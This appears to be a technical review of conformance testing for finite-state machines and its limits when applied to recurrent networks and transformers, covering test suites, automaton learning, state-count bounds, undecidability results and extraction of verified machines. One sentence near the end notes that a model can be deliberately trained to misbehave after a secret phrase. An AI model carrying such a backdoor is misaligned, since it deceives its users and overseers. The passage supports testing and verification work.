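If the system can't be reset, one long input sequence has to replace the separate tests that all these suites use. Lee and Yannakakis begin it with a homing sequence, which brings a correct system to a known state from any starting state. The reference also has to be strongly connected, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Otherwise, the test could get stuck in one part of the machine with other parts still unchecked.

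If faults add no states, allowing for a faulty reset need not make the test much longer. Lee and Yannakakis give a randomised way to construct a test for this case whose length grows at most in proportion to |I|n<sup>3</sup> + n<sup>4</sup> log n, compared with |I|n<sup>3</sup> for a reliable reset.

*A Generalization of a Popular Fault-Coverage-Preserving Test Set Transformation* (Kapus-Kolar, 2017), however, requires a system with extra states to be strongly connected too. This excludes the turnstile that never unlocks again after its first customer. The tester also usually needs a sequence to which the reference's start state responds differently from every other state, to confirm that the system started in the right state.

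When m is at least 2n, Kapus-Kolar knew of only one construction, by Inan and Ural, and corrected and generalised it. Like Hennie's method, it repeats parts of the test until some state must have recurred. Each main segment has at least (m − n)(m + 1)<sup>|I|<sup>m−n</sup> − 1</sup> inputs, so the length is doubly exponential in the number of extra states. For the turnstile, the minimum per segment is 250 inputs for m = 4, about 840,000 for m = 5 and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> for m = 6. If the system can be reset, the W-method needs only 48 short tests for m = 6.

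### When the reference is a list of requirements

Sometimes the tester has no reference machine, only requirements such as "the bar never opens unless somebody has paid". The tester can then try to learn a machine from the system and check that machine against the requirements.

The standard learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. An output query returns the system's response to a given input sequence. Angluin's original version is for machines that only accept or reject, and she called this a membership query. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine, the hypothesis, matches the system, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

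The learner keeps a list of access sequences and a list of separating sequences. If the system gives the same responses to every separating sequence after either of two access sequences, the learner treats both as leading to the same state. If adding an input to an access sequence produces a new pattern of responses, the learner adds a state. Once no new patterns appear, it builds a hypothesis. A counterexample to the hypothesis provides new sequences, and the learner repeats the process.

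On the turnstile that relocks at the third coin in a row, a learner whose only separating sequence is a push finds the bar locked at the start and free after one coin. Every further input leads to one of these two results, so the learner's first hypothesis is the two-state model of a correct turnstile, which is wrong for this system.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box directly, so testers commonly run a conformance suite with the hypothesis as the reference, as Kocsis and colleagues explain. In the turnstile example, the suite for k = 0 would accept the wrong model, but the suite for k = 1 would reject it and lead the learner to the missing state. If the turnstile relocked only at the fourth coin, the learner would stop at the wrong model even with k = 1. A learned model remains a conjecture unless the tester can justify a limit on the system's states or depth. With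 such a limit, passing a complete suite proves that the model is correct.

In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which looks for violations of the requirements while the learner's model is still incomplete. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite-state machine, checks each interim model, or hypothesis, against the requirements. If it finds a violation, the tester runs the inputs that led to it on the real system. Either the system also violates the requirement, or the hypothesis was wrong and the learner has a counterexample. If the hypothesis meets all the requirements, conformance tests compare it with the system.

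*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) measured how many queries black-box checking saves. The systems under test were simulated using 77 models of Bluetooth devices, implementations of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and industrial controllers. Each experiment ran with 50 random seeds. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full model first. It used 27.2% of the learning queries but only 1.9% of the testing queries.

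On the 30 industrial controllers, where learning was often incomplete, the method still found 94% of the violations. For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 requirements.

On some of the benchmarks, Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with tests generated directly from the requirements. They allowed ten times as many direct tests as black-box checking had needed queries. Black-box checking found every violation in every run. The direct tests found about 70% of the violations, and only about a quarter of those in all 50 runs. Finding a violation took an average of 260 queries with black-box checking and 1,498 tests with the direct method. Some of the benchmarks accept up to 200 different inputs, which limits complete suites to depth 2. Pellen and colleagues suspect that many of the systems have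 states deeper than that.

These figures measure how fast the method finds faults, but provide little evidence about whether it can certify that there are none. For most benchmarks, the experimenters stopped testing once the hypothesis matched the model they had started from. A tester with a real black box could not know when that happened. However, a tester who observes a violation can report it without any assumption about states or depth.

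### Choosing an assumption

The table assumes a reliable reset except where it says otherwise. "State limit" means that the system has at most m states.

| What the tester can justify | What to use | What passing certifies |
|---|---|---|
| State limit with small k | W, Wp, HSI, or the shorter H, SPY and SPYH suites | Exact equivalence |
| Small depth r | W, Wp or HSI with k = r | Exact equivalence, possibly with many extra states |
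| State limit and complete lists of conditions and formulas | Representative inputs with any suite complete for m states | Exact equivalence on all inputs |
| State limit and reference states more than 2t apart | W, Wp or HSI with those separating sequences | Every output within t of the reference's |
| State limit and strong connection, but no reset | One long checking sequence, practical only for very small k | Exact equivalence |
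| Requirements only | Black-box checking | No violation found; compliance only with a justified limit and a complete final suite |

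## How many states a neural network has

A neural network's memory limits how many states it can have, as it does for any other device, because real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits (fixed precision). The classical bounds therefore apply to neural networks, but the number of states is so large that nobody could run the test suites they require.

### Counting the states

A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and carries a fixed-size memory of D numbers from each step to the next. Their new values depend only on the old ones and the current input. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that if each number has b bits, the network has at most 2<sup>bD</sup> states. For 512 numbers in 32-bit floating point, the bound is 2<sup>16,384</sup>. Some bit patterns stand for infinity or an invalid result, and leaving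 them out reduces the bound to about 2<sup>16,381</sup>, or 10<sup>4,931</sup>.

Most language models are transformers, which predict each token from the earlier ones using a mechanism called attention. A transformer can use only the tokens in its context window, so its state is the text currently in the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens has about T<sup>K</sup> states. If the tester supplies the tokens and reads off the most probable next token each time, the model is a Mealy machine with these states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, it can have about 10<sup>40,000</sup> states.

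Most of these histories are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the realistic number is closer to Tb<sup>K−1</sup>, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. But even with b = 10, about 10<sup>8,004</sup> histories remain, and a tester who counts only sensible text can't make any claim about how the system behaves on gibberish.

The number of states would also shrink if many histories were equivalent. A model that ignored everything except the last token would have at most 100,000 states. But suppose a model can repeat any passage of 3,000 tokens on request. If two passages first differ at token i, the tester can ask for a repetition and supply its first i − 1 tokens, and the model must then produce a different next token for each passage. No two of the 10<sup>15,000</sup> possible passages therefore lead to equivalent states, so this skill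 alone requires at least that many states.

### What the classical bounds require

A complete suite for k extra states has to apply at least n|I|<sup>k+1</sup> inputs. For a single-state reference with 100,000 possible inputs, allowing two extra states requires applying at least 10<sup>15</sup> inputs, which takes about 32 years at a million inputs a second. If the reference is a model that can repeat passages, n is at least 10<sup>15,000</sup>. The tester then needs at least 10<sup>15,005</sup> inputs even without extra states, because any single transition could be faulty.

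If the tester knows only how much memory the system has, k can be almost as large as the total number of states. The table shows the effect for a small reference. The first two rows are for systems with two possible inputs, like the turnstile, and the last is for a system with 100,000.

| System under test | Bits of memory | Most states possible | Digits in the minimum number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
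| Turnstile controller with a spare byte | 9 | 512 | 155 |
| Recurrent network, 512 numbers of 32 bits | 16,384 | 10<sup>4,931</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>4,930</sup> |
| Language model, window of 8,000 tokens | 132,877 | 10<sup>40,000</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>40,000</sup> |

The minimum number of inputs grows doubly exponentially with the number of bits of memory, because each additional bit doubles the number of states and so roughly squares the minimum. For the turnstile controller, going from nine bits to ten raises the minimum from about 10<sup>154</sup> to about 10<sup>308</sup>.

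These numbers are so extreme partly because the fault domain contains every machine with that many states, including machines whose transitions follow no pattern. A network's weights determine all of its transitions, so 16 gigabytes of weights can define at most 2<sup>1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup></sup> different machines, a number with about 39 billion digits. The number of machines with 10<sup>40,000</sup> states has more than 10<sup>40,000</sup> digits. Nearly all the machines that the suite has to rule out are therefore too complicated for any network of that size to implement, but a limit on the number of states does not exclude them.

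Limiting the depth of faults removes one of the two exponentials. Any 8,000 tokens fill the window, so every state of the language model lies within 8,000 inputs of the start. At depth 8,000, a complete suite still needs at least 10<sup>40,005</sup> inputs, far too many to run. A much smaller depth is plausible only if the access sequences already lead close to every state, which would take about 10<sup>15,000</sup> access sequences for a model that can repeat passages. For a recurrent network, even the depth can be astronomical, because the network's memory could act as a counter, as in the faulty turnstile.

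### Small transformers that need huge automata

All these counts except the one for repeated passages are upper limits. Merging equivalent states may reduce them, but it does not always turn a small network into a small machine. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for some transformers of an idealised kind, even the smallest equivalent finite automaton is at least doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

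Their transformers read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In each layer, every position scores the other positions and copies information from the one with the highest score, which is called unique hard attention. Ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost candidate, depending on the layer. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, a weighted average over many positions. The idealised transformers have no position numbers, but a layer can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. The construction needs only fixed-precision integers.

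The proof begins with a transformer that checks whether a string lists binary numbers in order. With four bits, the string looks like 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111. At each # sign, the transformer attends to the previous # sign and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. The transformer's size grows polynomially with the number of bits, but each additional bit doubles the number of blocks in the shortest string it accepts.

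These numbers then serve as column labels. After 1111 the count starts again at 0000, and each complete count forms a row of cells containing one symbol each. At each cell, the transformer can look up the cell in the same column of the previous row by attending to the most recent position with the same label, since the attention score is highest when all the bits match. It can therefore check each row against the one before.

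This is enough to check the record of a computation, where each row shows the memory of a simple computer after one more step. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a machine that writes 2<sup>N</sup> zeros and then counts up in binary until all of them are ones, which takes at least 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> steps. The transformer's size is polynomial in N, but it accepts only a complete and correct record, so the shortest string it accepts has at least 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> symbols. For N = 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup> symbols.

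Suppose the reference rejects every string, so that as an automaton it has one state. The counting transformer matches it on every string of fewer than 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> symbols but is not equivalent to it. An automaton with m states that behaved like the counting transformer would differ from the reference on some string of at most 1 + m − 1 = m symbols, so m must be at least 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup>. A recurrent network with the same behaviour would need at least 2<sup>N</sup> bits of memory, which makes it exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that an automaton of doubly exponential size is always enough.

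Such a record would not fit in the window of a language model limited to 8,000 tokens. The window has room for the simple counting string with nine-bit numbers (5,632 symbols), but not for the one with ten-bit numbers (12,288 symbols). For these models, a revealing input never has to be longer than the window. But the nine-bit example shows that the shortest revealing input can fill most of the window, so a suite of short prompts would miss the difference.

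The general problem is hard even when the weights are known. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether two of their transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve the problem using memory exponential in the size of the transformers, and the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable in exponential memory.

The hardness follows from the same construction. For any computation that needs exponential memory, one can build a small transformer that accepts only records of successful runs. This transformer is equivalent to one that rejects every input if and only if no successful run exists. A general equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any such computation has a successful run. Under standard assumptions, the checker would need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

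Checking whether two automata are equivalent takes polynomial time when both are written out as tables of states. The transformers are harder to compare because they describe very large machines compactly. The result concerns the worst case, and some pairs are easy to compare, such as two transformers with identical weights.

### What soft attention can and cannot do

The counting construction must find the most recent cell with a given label, which fixed-precision soft attention cannot do in general. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers with this kind of attention that attend only to earlier positions and have no position encoding (added information about each token's position). It shows that they can recognise exactly the same sets of strings as automata that never return to a state after leaving it.

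Such a transformer can detect that a symbol has occurred, or that several symbols have occurred in a certain order. On strings of unlimited length, it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even, whether brackets are balanced (even if they are never nested), or which symbol came last. It also cannot imitate the turnstile, which returns to its locked state after every customer. Adding one attention head that attends only to the previous input would fix this, because the turnstile's response depends only on the current input and the one before. Many deployed models have position encodings or heads of this kind, so these exact limits do not apply to them.

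The same restriction helps the tester. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two of these transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. Two such transformers run side by side form a single machine that also never returns to a state it has left. If a string leads to a disagreement, every symbol that leaves the machine's state unchanged can be deleted, and the remaining string still leads to the disagreement. Each remaining symbol moves the machine to a new state, so the string is at most as long as the longest chain of states, which C bounds. The combination locks that make ordinary test suites so large are not in this class, because they return to earlier states after a wrong input.

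C is enormous. Henry and colleagues give two formulas, and the tester can use whichever gives the smaller value. One has a factor equal to the number of values a stored number can take, raised to the power d + 1, where d is how many numbers each attention head works with. For 16-bit numbers and d = 64, that factor alone exceeds 10<sup>300</sup>. The other depends on the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and a constant that grows with precision. With 32 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it gives more than 10<sup>124</sup> even if that constant is 1. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too large to give realistic numbers.

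The exponential is unavoidable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2<sup>p</sup> a's. With 16 bits, the shortest string that distinguishes it from a transformer that rejects everything has 65,536 symbols. The paper also proves that a singly exponential length is always enough for fixed-precision soft attention. If the precision inside attention may grow with the length of the input, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length.

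The shortest distinguishing string may be very long but still have a short description. In the last example, the description is "a, 65,536 times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two inequivalent fixed-precision transformers always differ on some string with a short description of this kind, which can say that a block repeats many times. "Short" means polynomial in the size of the logical formulas that describe the two transformers' behaviour. A suite of all strings with such descriptions is therefore complete, and the number of tests is exponential in the size of the formulas. The previous bound was doubly exponential. To use the result on a black box, the tester would need a limit on the size of its formula, which is no easier to justify than a limit on its number of states.

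### Whether trained networks look like this

People designed the counting transformers and combination locks by hand. The theorems show what a network of a given size could do, but a tester might reasonably doubt that training would produce networks like these.

Li and Cotterell trained transformers to recognise 12 sets of strings, with 15 runs per set. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. For each of the five sets within the theoretical limits, at least one run got every test right, but no run did so on any of the other seven. The best run at telling whether the number of a's was even was right 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a perfect run on all 12 sets. The transformers used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for attention to cover strings of this length evenly, but they still showed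 no ability beyond what the theory allows.

Trained transformers also have trouble with some tasks that are within the limits. For any fixed k, a fixed-precision transformer can in principle check that a string has an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. Zetzsche and colleagues note that the formula for this task grows linearly with k, while the formula for "more than k a's" grows only with the number of digits in k. In experiments, transformers learned the "more than k" task almost perfectly and generalized to longer strings, but they failed to do so on the even-number task for values of k as small as 50.

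Henry and colleagues likewise found that tasks which need a larger transformer also need more and longer training examples. The size of the network they trained made relatively little difference. So networks capable of more complicated behaviour usually did not learn it when a simple rule fitted the data.

A network can have far fewer actual states than possible ones. Papazov and colleagues trained a small recurrent controller to simulate Turing machines. Its 15 hidden numbers, at 32 bits each, could take 2<sup>480</sup> combinations of values. From trained controllers of this kind, they extracted machines that provably behave like the 15-state controller that supplied the training examples.

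The researchers chose tasks with short, exact rules for these experiments, and Henry and colleagues also kept only the runs that fitted all the training data. Nobody has a comparable rule for ordinary language, and a model that can repeat long passages needs a vast number of states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 10<sup>9,632</sup> possible transitions and was trained on only 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, so the training data directly covered almost none of them.

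Ordinary training can also leave rare faults, such as the Neural GPU's failures on long carries, and someone can deliberately train a model to misbehave after a secret phrase. A certificate of exact equivalence requires a limit on states, depth or formula size. A tester who has watched the training, or has good reason to trust whoever did it, may consider elaborate faults improbable, but that judgement does not establish such a limit.

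## Networks with unbounded memory and proofs through extracted machines

A limit on the number of states, even a huge one, lets the tester calculate how long the tests have to be. Some systems have no such limit, because the network's numbers have unlimited precision, its precision or context grows with the input, or it uses external memory such as a tape, files or a software tool. In each case, checking equivalence can become undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of systems, even if it can read their weights, which a black-box tester can't do.

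The proofs rely on Turing machines. A Turing machine is a finite-state controller that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and with the right controller it can carry out any computation that a computer can. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem.

### Exact arithmetic

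A number with unlimited precision can store an unlimited amount of information. In 1992, Siegelmann and Sontag used this to show that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. They stored a string of bits as the base-4 digits of a fraction. Dividing the fraction by 4 makes room for a new digit at the front, and multiplying by 4 moves the front digit into the integer part. Two such fractions can hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position.

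Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) applied this construction to language models in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton, even if the automaton has only one state.

In the proof, the only symbols are the letter a and an end marker. The automaton chooses each with probability 1/2 at every step, so it produces a string of n a's with probability 1/2<sup>n+1</sup>. The network simulates one step of a Turing machine for every symbol. While the Turing machine is running, the network gives both symbols the same score, so each has probability 1/2. If the machine stops, the network raises the score for a, and the probability of a becomes 2/3. The network therefore matches the automaton on every string if and only if the Turing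 machine never stops.

The result assumes the network computes with exact fractions. Each bit on the simulated tape takes one base-4 digit, and a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 such digits. A network with fixed precision is a finite-state machine.

A weaker question is decidable even with exact fractions. Suppose each model's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1, and the tester only wants to know whether some string's probability differs between the models by more than c. An algorithm can list strings until the list has a total probability of at least 1 − c under each model, then compare the models on those strings. Every other string has a probability of at most c under both, so it can't differ by more than c. For language models, c would have to be tiny, because almost every long text has a tiny probability. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that, if the strings have a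 maximum length, the question is NP-hard, even for a network whose numbers need only two bits each. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can answer it efficiently in every case.

### Precision that grows with the input

A transformer's attention computes averages over its input, and the exact average over a longer input needs more digits. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that this growth in precision is enough to make it undecidable whether a transformer with two layers of softmax attention accepts any string. A transformer that accepts nothing is equivalent to a reference that rejects everything, so equivalence is undecidable too. For the result to hold, inputs of any length must be allowed, and the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the input length. The transformers need no position encodings.

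The proof turns polynomial equations into transformers. Let x be the number of a's in the input, y the number of b's, and N the total length including an end marker. A head that attends equally to all positions can compute x/N, the share of a's. To multiply this by y/N, every position with a b keeps the value x/N, every other position replaces it with 0, and the next layer takes the average, which is xy/N<sup>2</sup>. The end marker occurs exactly once, so multiplying by its share, 1/N, can bring all terms of the polynomial to the same denominator without changing their numerators. The transformer adds up the terms and accepts if the polynomial is strictly between −1 and 1, which means it is zero because its value is a whole number.

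The transformer therefore accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem.

Even simple equations can have large solutions. The smallest whole-number solution of x<sup>2</sup> − 61(y + 1)<sup>2</sup> = 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979. The corresponding transformer rejects every string of fewer than 1.99 billion symbols. A tester who knew the weights could find a string it accepts, because there is a method for solving equations of this kind, but no method works for all polynomial equations.

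### A finite controller with an outside memory

A language model that can write files has a fixed context window and fixed-precision weights, but the text it stores can keep growing. Papazov and colleagues study a much simpler system of this kind, in which a finite-state controller moves around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves or stops. Its trace is the list of symbols it reads, symbols it writes and moves it makes.

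They prove that no algorithm can take the descriptions of two such controllers and return a length L such that, if the controllers' traces agree on all inputs of up to L symbols, they agree on all inputs.

To see why, suppose we have any Turing machine and any input for it. We can build two controllers that both simulate the machine on that input, running one step for each symbol the controllers receive. The controllers act identically until their final actions, which differ if the Turing machine has stopped by then and match otherwise. The two controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when the Turing machine never stops.

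Every run of these controllers ends after finitely many steps. If an algorithm could compute L, we could run both controllers on every input of up to L symbols and compare the traces. We would then know whether the Turing machine ever stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

Every pair of controllers has a suitable L. It is the length of the shortest input that reveals a difference between them, or zero if they don't differ. But no formula based on the numbers of states and symbols can give a sufficient length, as n + m − 1 does for ordinary finite-state machines, because the formula would be such an algorithm. The lengths can be large even for small machines. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a Turing machine with five states and two symbols that starts on an empty tape and stops after 47,176,870 steps. Two controllers built from it would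 agree on every input shorter than that.

The undecidability comes from the grid. The controllers are ordinary finite-state machines whose inputs are the symbols they read and whose outputs are their actions. If the tester could feed them any symbols directly, sequences of n + m − 1 symbols would again be enough. On the grid, the tester chooses only the starting contents. After that, what a controller reads depends on what it has written and where it has moved, so some sequences of symbols never occur. Two controllers may respond differently to such a sequence and still behave identically on every input. It is hard to determine whether a sequence that would separate them can occur.

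Feeding in symbols directly is therefore a stricter test. Controllers that pass it also agree on the grid, but it can reject a controller that would never go wrong in use. For a language model with files and tools, the equivalent test would replace file contents and tool replies with text the tester chooses. The finite-state bounds would then apply, but they depend on the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

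### Wrong controllers and long tests

The faulty controller for binary addition is correct on all numbers of up to three digits. It uses its three extra states to count the digits of the first number as it moves over them. If it reaches a fourth digit, it stops and leaves the sum unchanged. On 1111 + 1, the traces differ at the fourth step, where the reference moves right and the faulty controller stops.

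Papazov and colleagues also constructed a faulty controller for binary multiplication, with 38 states where the reference has 32. It stops at the sixth digit of the first number, so its traces are correct for all 3,844 pairs of numbers with up to five digits. The training examples went up to three digits for addition and five for multiplication, and even a complete set of traces at those lengths would not have ruled out either fault.

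One test with a longer first number exposes both of these controllers. But a controller can also store its count on the grid, which has unlimited room, and then the number of states no longer limits how late a fault can appear.

The researchers tested their trained networks on much longer numbers, up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. To pass, a network had to match every action of the reference on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of nines takes 50,070,010 steps.

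The main experiments had nine training runs per task. Five runs passed at the maximum length for binary addition, five for decimal addition, three for binary multiplication and two for decimal multiplication. All nine binary addition networks handled random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers, so the four that failed did so only on repeated digits. In a separate experiment, one network handled random pairs of that length at a point in training when it could handle repeated digits only up to length 526. Testing on random numbers alone would have given a misleading result, as with the Neural GPU.

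These tests are strong evidence that the successful networks learned the right rule, especially since they trained on only 25 traces of binary addition. But no general method can turn success at 5,000 digits into a proof for all lengths. The procedure also tested the maximum length first and skipped the shorter ones if the network passed.

### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

The lemma rules out an algorithm that works for all pairs of controllers, but a proof for a particular pair may still be possible. A trained network is too complicated for such a proof because its numbers can take so many values. Researchers therefore try to extract a small machine that behaves like the network, then compare that machine with the reference. Extraction requires access to the network's internal states, so this approach doesn't work for a true black box.

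Early methods from the 1990s divided the space of internal states into cells or clusters and treated each one as a state of the extracted machine. Omlin and Giles, for example, cut the range of every stored number into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per number, a network with 50 stored numbers has 2<sup>50</sup> cells.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead used the L* algorithm. They answered its output queries by running the network on the queried string. To answer equivalence queries, they built a coarse model of the network by dividing its internal states into regions, starting with a single region. They then compared this model with L*'s hypothesis, the machine learned so far.

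Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some continuation separates these states, so the hypothesis predicts different answers for the two continued strings, while the coarse model predicts the same answer for both. The program runs the network on both continued strings. If either answer differs from the hypothesis's prediction, L* has a counterexample. If both match, the region contains internal states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

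Weiss and colleagues compared this guided search with random sampling on two recurrent networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets. The strings could contain 26 letters and a pair of brackets. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, including strings with brackets nested 11 deep. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

| Network | Search method | Agreement with the network on the training strings | Nesting depth that the extracted machine handled |
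|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Guided | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

Random sampling did badly because random strings hardly ever contain deeply nested brackets that balance. For the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, random sampling produced two counterexamples and the guided search produced ten. One of the ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, even though it had made no mistakes on its training data.

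The method found faults even more quickly in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the guided search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the guided search never produced a usable machine for this network. Its last complete hypothesis had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training strings.

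The search stops when the hypothesis and the coarse model agree, but both can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement does not guarantee equivalence with the network. They ran 54 experiments with small, randomly generated languages. The program recovered the training language exactly in 36 of them, and in one it accepted a two-state machine that described the network poorly.

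### Extraction from transformers

A transformer carries no fixed-size memory from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what to treat as its state. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before the final output layer as the state. They trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages, with three runs per language, and applied an extended version of the 2018 method. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100.

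The method recovered the correct machine in all three runs for five of the languages. For the language of all strings that start with a one, it did so in two runs, and in the third the transformer had not learned the language well.

The results for Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, show that extraction can miss a network's errors. The transformers learned this task badly, on average making their first mistake after about 17 symbols and doing no better than guessing near the end of the test strings. Yet in two of the three runs, the method returned the correct two-state machine in under a quarter of a second. It had apparently searched only strings short enough for the transformer to get right. A tester could easily prove that the extracted machine was equivalent to the reference, even though the transformer itself was not.

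Extraction can also reveal faults that a common accuracy measure misses. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on valid strings, and these never learned that a string stays invalid once it has broken the rules. For instance, transformers trained on strings of ones did not learn to reject strings that contain a zero. In another common task, the transformer predicts which symbols may come next, and researchers count a string as rejected once it contains a symbol that the transformer considered invalid. Later predictions don't affect the score, so a transformer can score perfectly and still have learned the wrong language.

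Zhang, Wei and Sun trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted a machine from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene point out that the machine reflects the internal states of the recurrent network rather than those of the transformer. A tester would have to show both that the machine matches the recurrent network and that the recurrent network matches the transformer.

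For some tasks, no small machine exists. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) considers grammars with a limited number of levels, in which phrases are built from smaller phrases. A transformer can process them one level per stage, but an equivalent automaton needs a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of levels. Nested brackets show the same effect. A machine only has to count the open brackets when there is one kind, but with two kinds it has to remember the order in which they were opened, which takes more than two billion states at a nesting depth of 30.

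### Eight proofs

The networks of Papazov and colleagues were easier to analyse because they kept most of their data on the grid, so the controller only had to store which part of the procedure it was carrying out. The researchers used two methods to extract a machine from the controller.

In the first method, the researchers ran the trained network on sample inputs and recorded its internal states. They linked any two states closer together than some threshold, and each group of linked states became a state of the machine. If two states in a group produced different actions for the same symbol, the threshold was too large, so the researchers halved it and started again. If the two states produced the same action but led to different groups, the researchers merged those groups. Finally, they merged equivalent states of the machine.

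The second method works for a version of the network whose weights are probabilities. For each state and each symbol read, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next states, symbols to write and moves. After normal training, the researchers continued for 5,000 updates with a growing penalty on uncertainty, until nearly all the probability in each case was on one option. They then kept only the most probable option. The method did not work for decimal arithmetic because these networks failed to learn even small sets of decimal examples.

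The table shows the numbers of states. The interpreter is a controller that reads the description of a Turing machine from the grid and simulates that machine.

| Task | Reference | Extracted by grouping | Extracted by sharpening probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | none |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | none |
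| Interpreter | 15 | 44 | 28 |

All eight extracted machines have more states than their references, but each provably produces the same traces on every valid input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them.

Binary addition shows how the proofs work. In each round, the reference erases the last remaining digit of the second number, moves left to the first number, and adds the digit there in the matching place. After k rounds, the first number has grown by the value of the last k digits of the original second number. This invariant holds at the start and each round preserves it, so by induction it holds for numbers of any length. The invariant also determines which symbols the reference can encounter at each point.

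The proof uses this to divide the procedure into 27 phases, such as "look for the plus sign" or "pass on a carry". It matches each phase with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, a program checks that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move, and go to states matched with the same next phase. For the 22-state machine, this takes 50 checks.

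Both controllers start in matching states on identical grids. If the grids are identical before a step, the controllers read the same symbol and take the same action, so the grids stay identical. The traces therefore agree for as long as the controllers run. The 50 checks cover inputs of every length because, by induction, no other situations can arise. Finding such phases took insight into this particular algorithm, and by the lemma no procedure can find a proof or a counterexample for every pair of controllers.

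The proofs for the interpreter show that the extracted machines correctly simulate every Turing machine with binary data on every non-empty input. The 44-state machine fails on an empty input because it has no rule for a blank cell at the start. Grouping produces rules only for situations that occurred in the sample runs.

### From the extracted machine back to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted machines. To apply them to a trained network, one also has to know that the network always acts as its extracted machine does. Papazov and colleagues state a separate assumption for each extraction method.

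The grouping method relies on the assumption that the extracted machine is stable, meaning that grouping the internal states with the same threshold produces the same machine no matter how many valid runs are added to the sample. Under this assumption, any run of the network follows a path that the machine already contains.

The researchers tested this by adding the sample runs one at a time and noting when the machine last changed. For binary addition, it stayed the same from the 4th of 100 runs onwards, and for the interpreter from the 23rd of 100. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, which is much weaker evidence. The samples were also short, with at most ten digits per number for addition and five for multiplication, so they provide little evidence about whether small errors in the internal states build up over millions of steps.

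The tests with 5,000-digit numbers only partly fill this gap. They ran the network with a faster method that multiplies its matrices in a different order, while the extraction used the ordinary step-by-step method. Rounding can make the two methods' results differ, and the researchers say the assumption must hold for the particular arithmetic in use.

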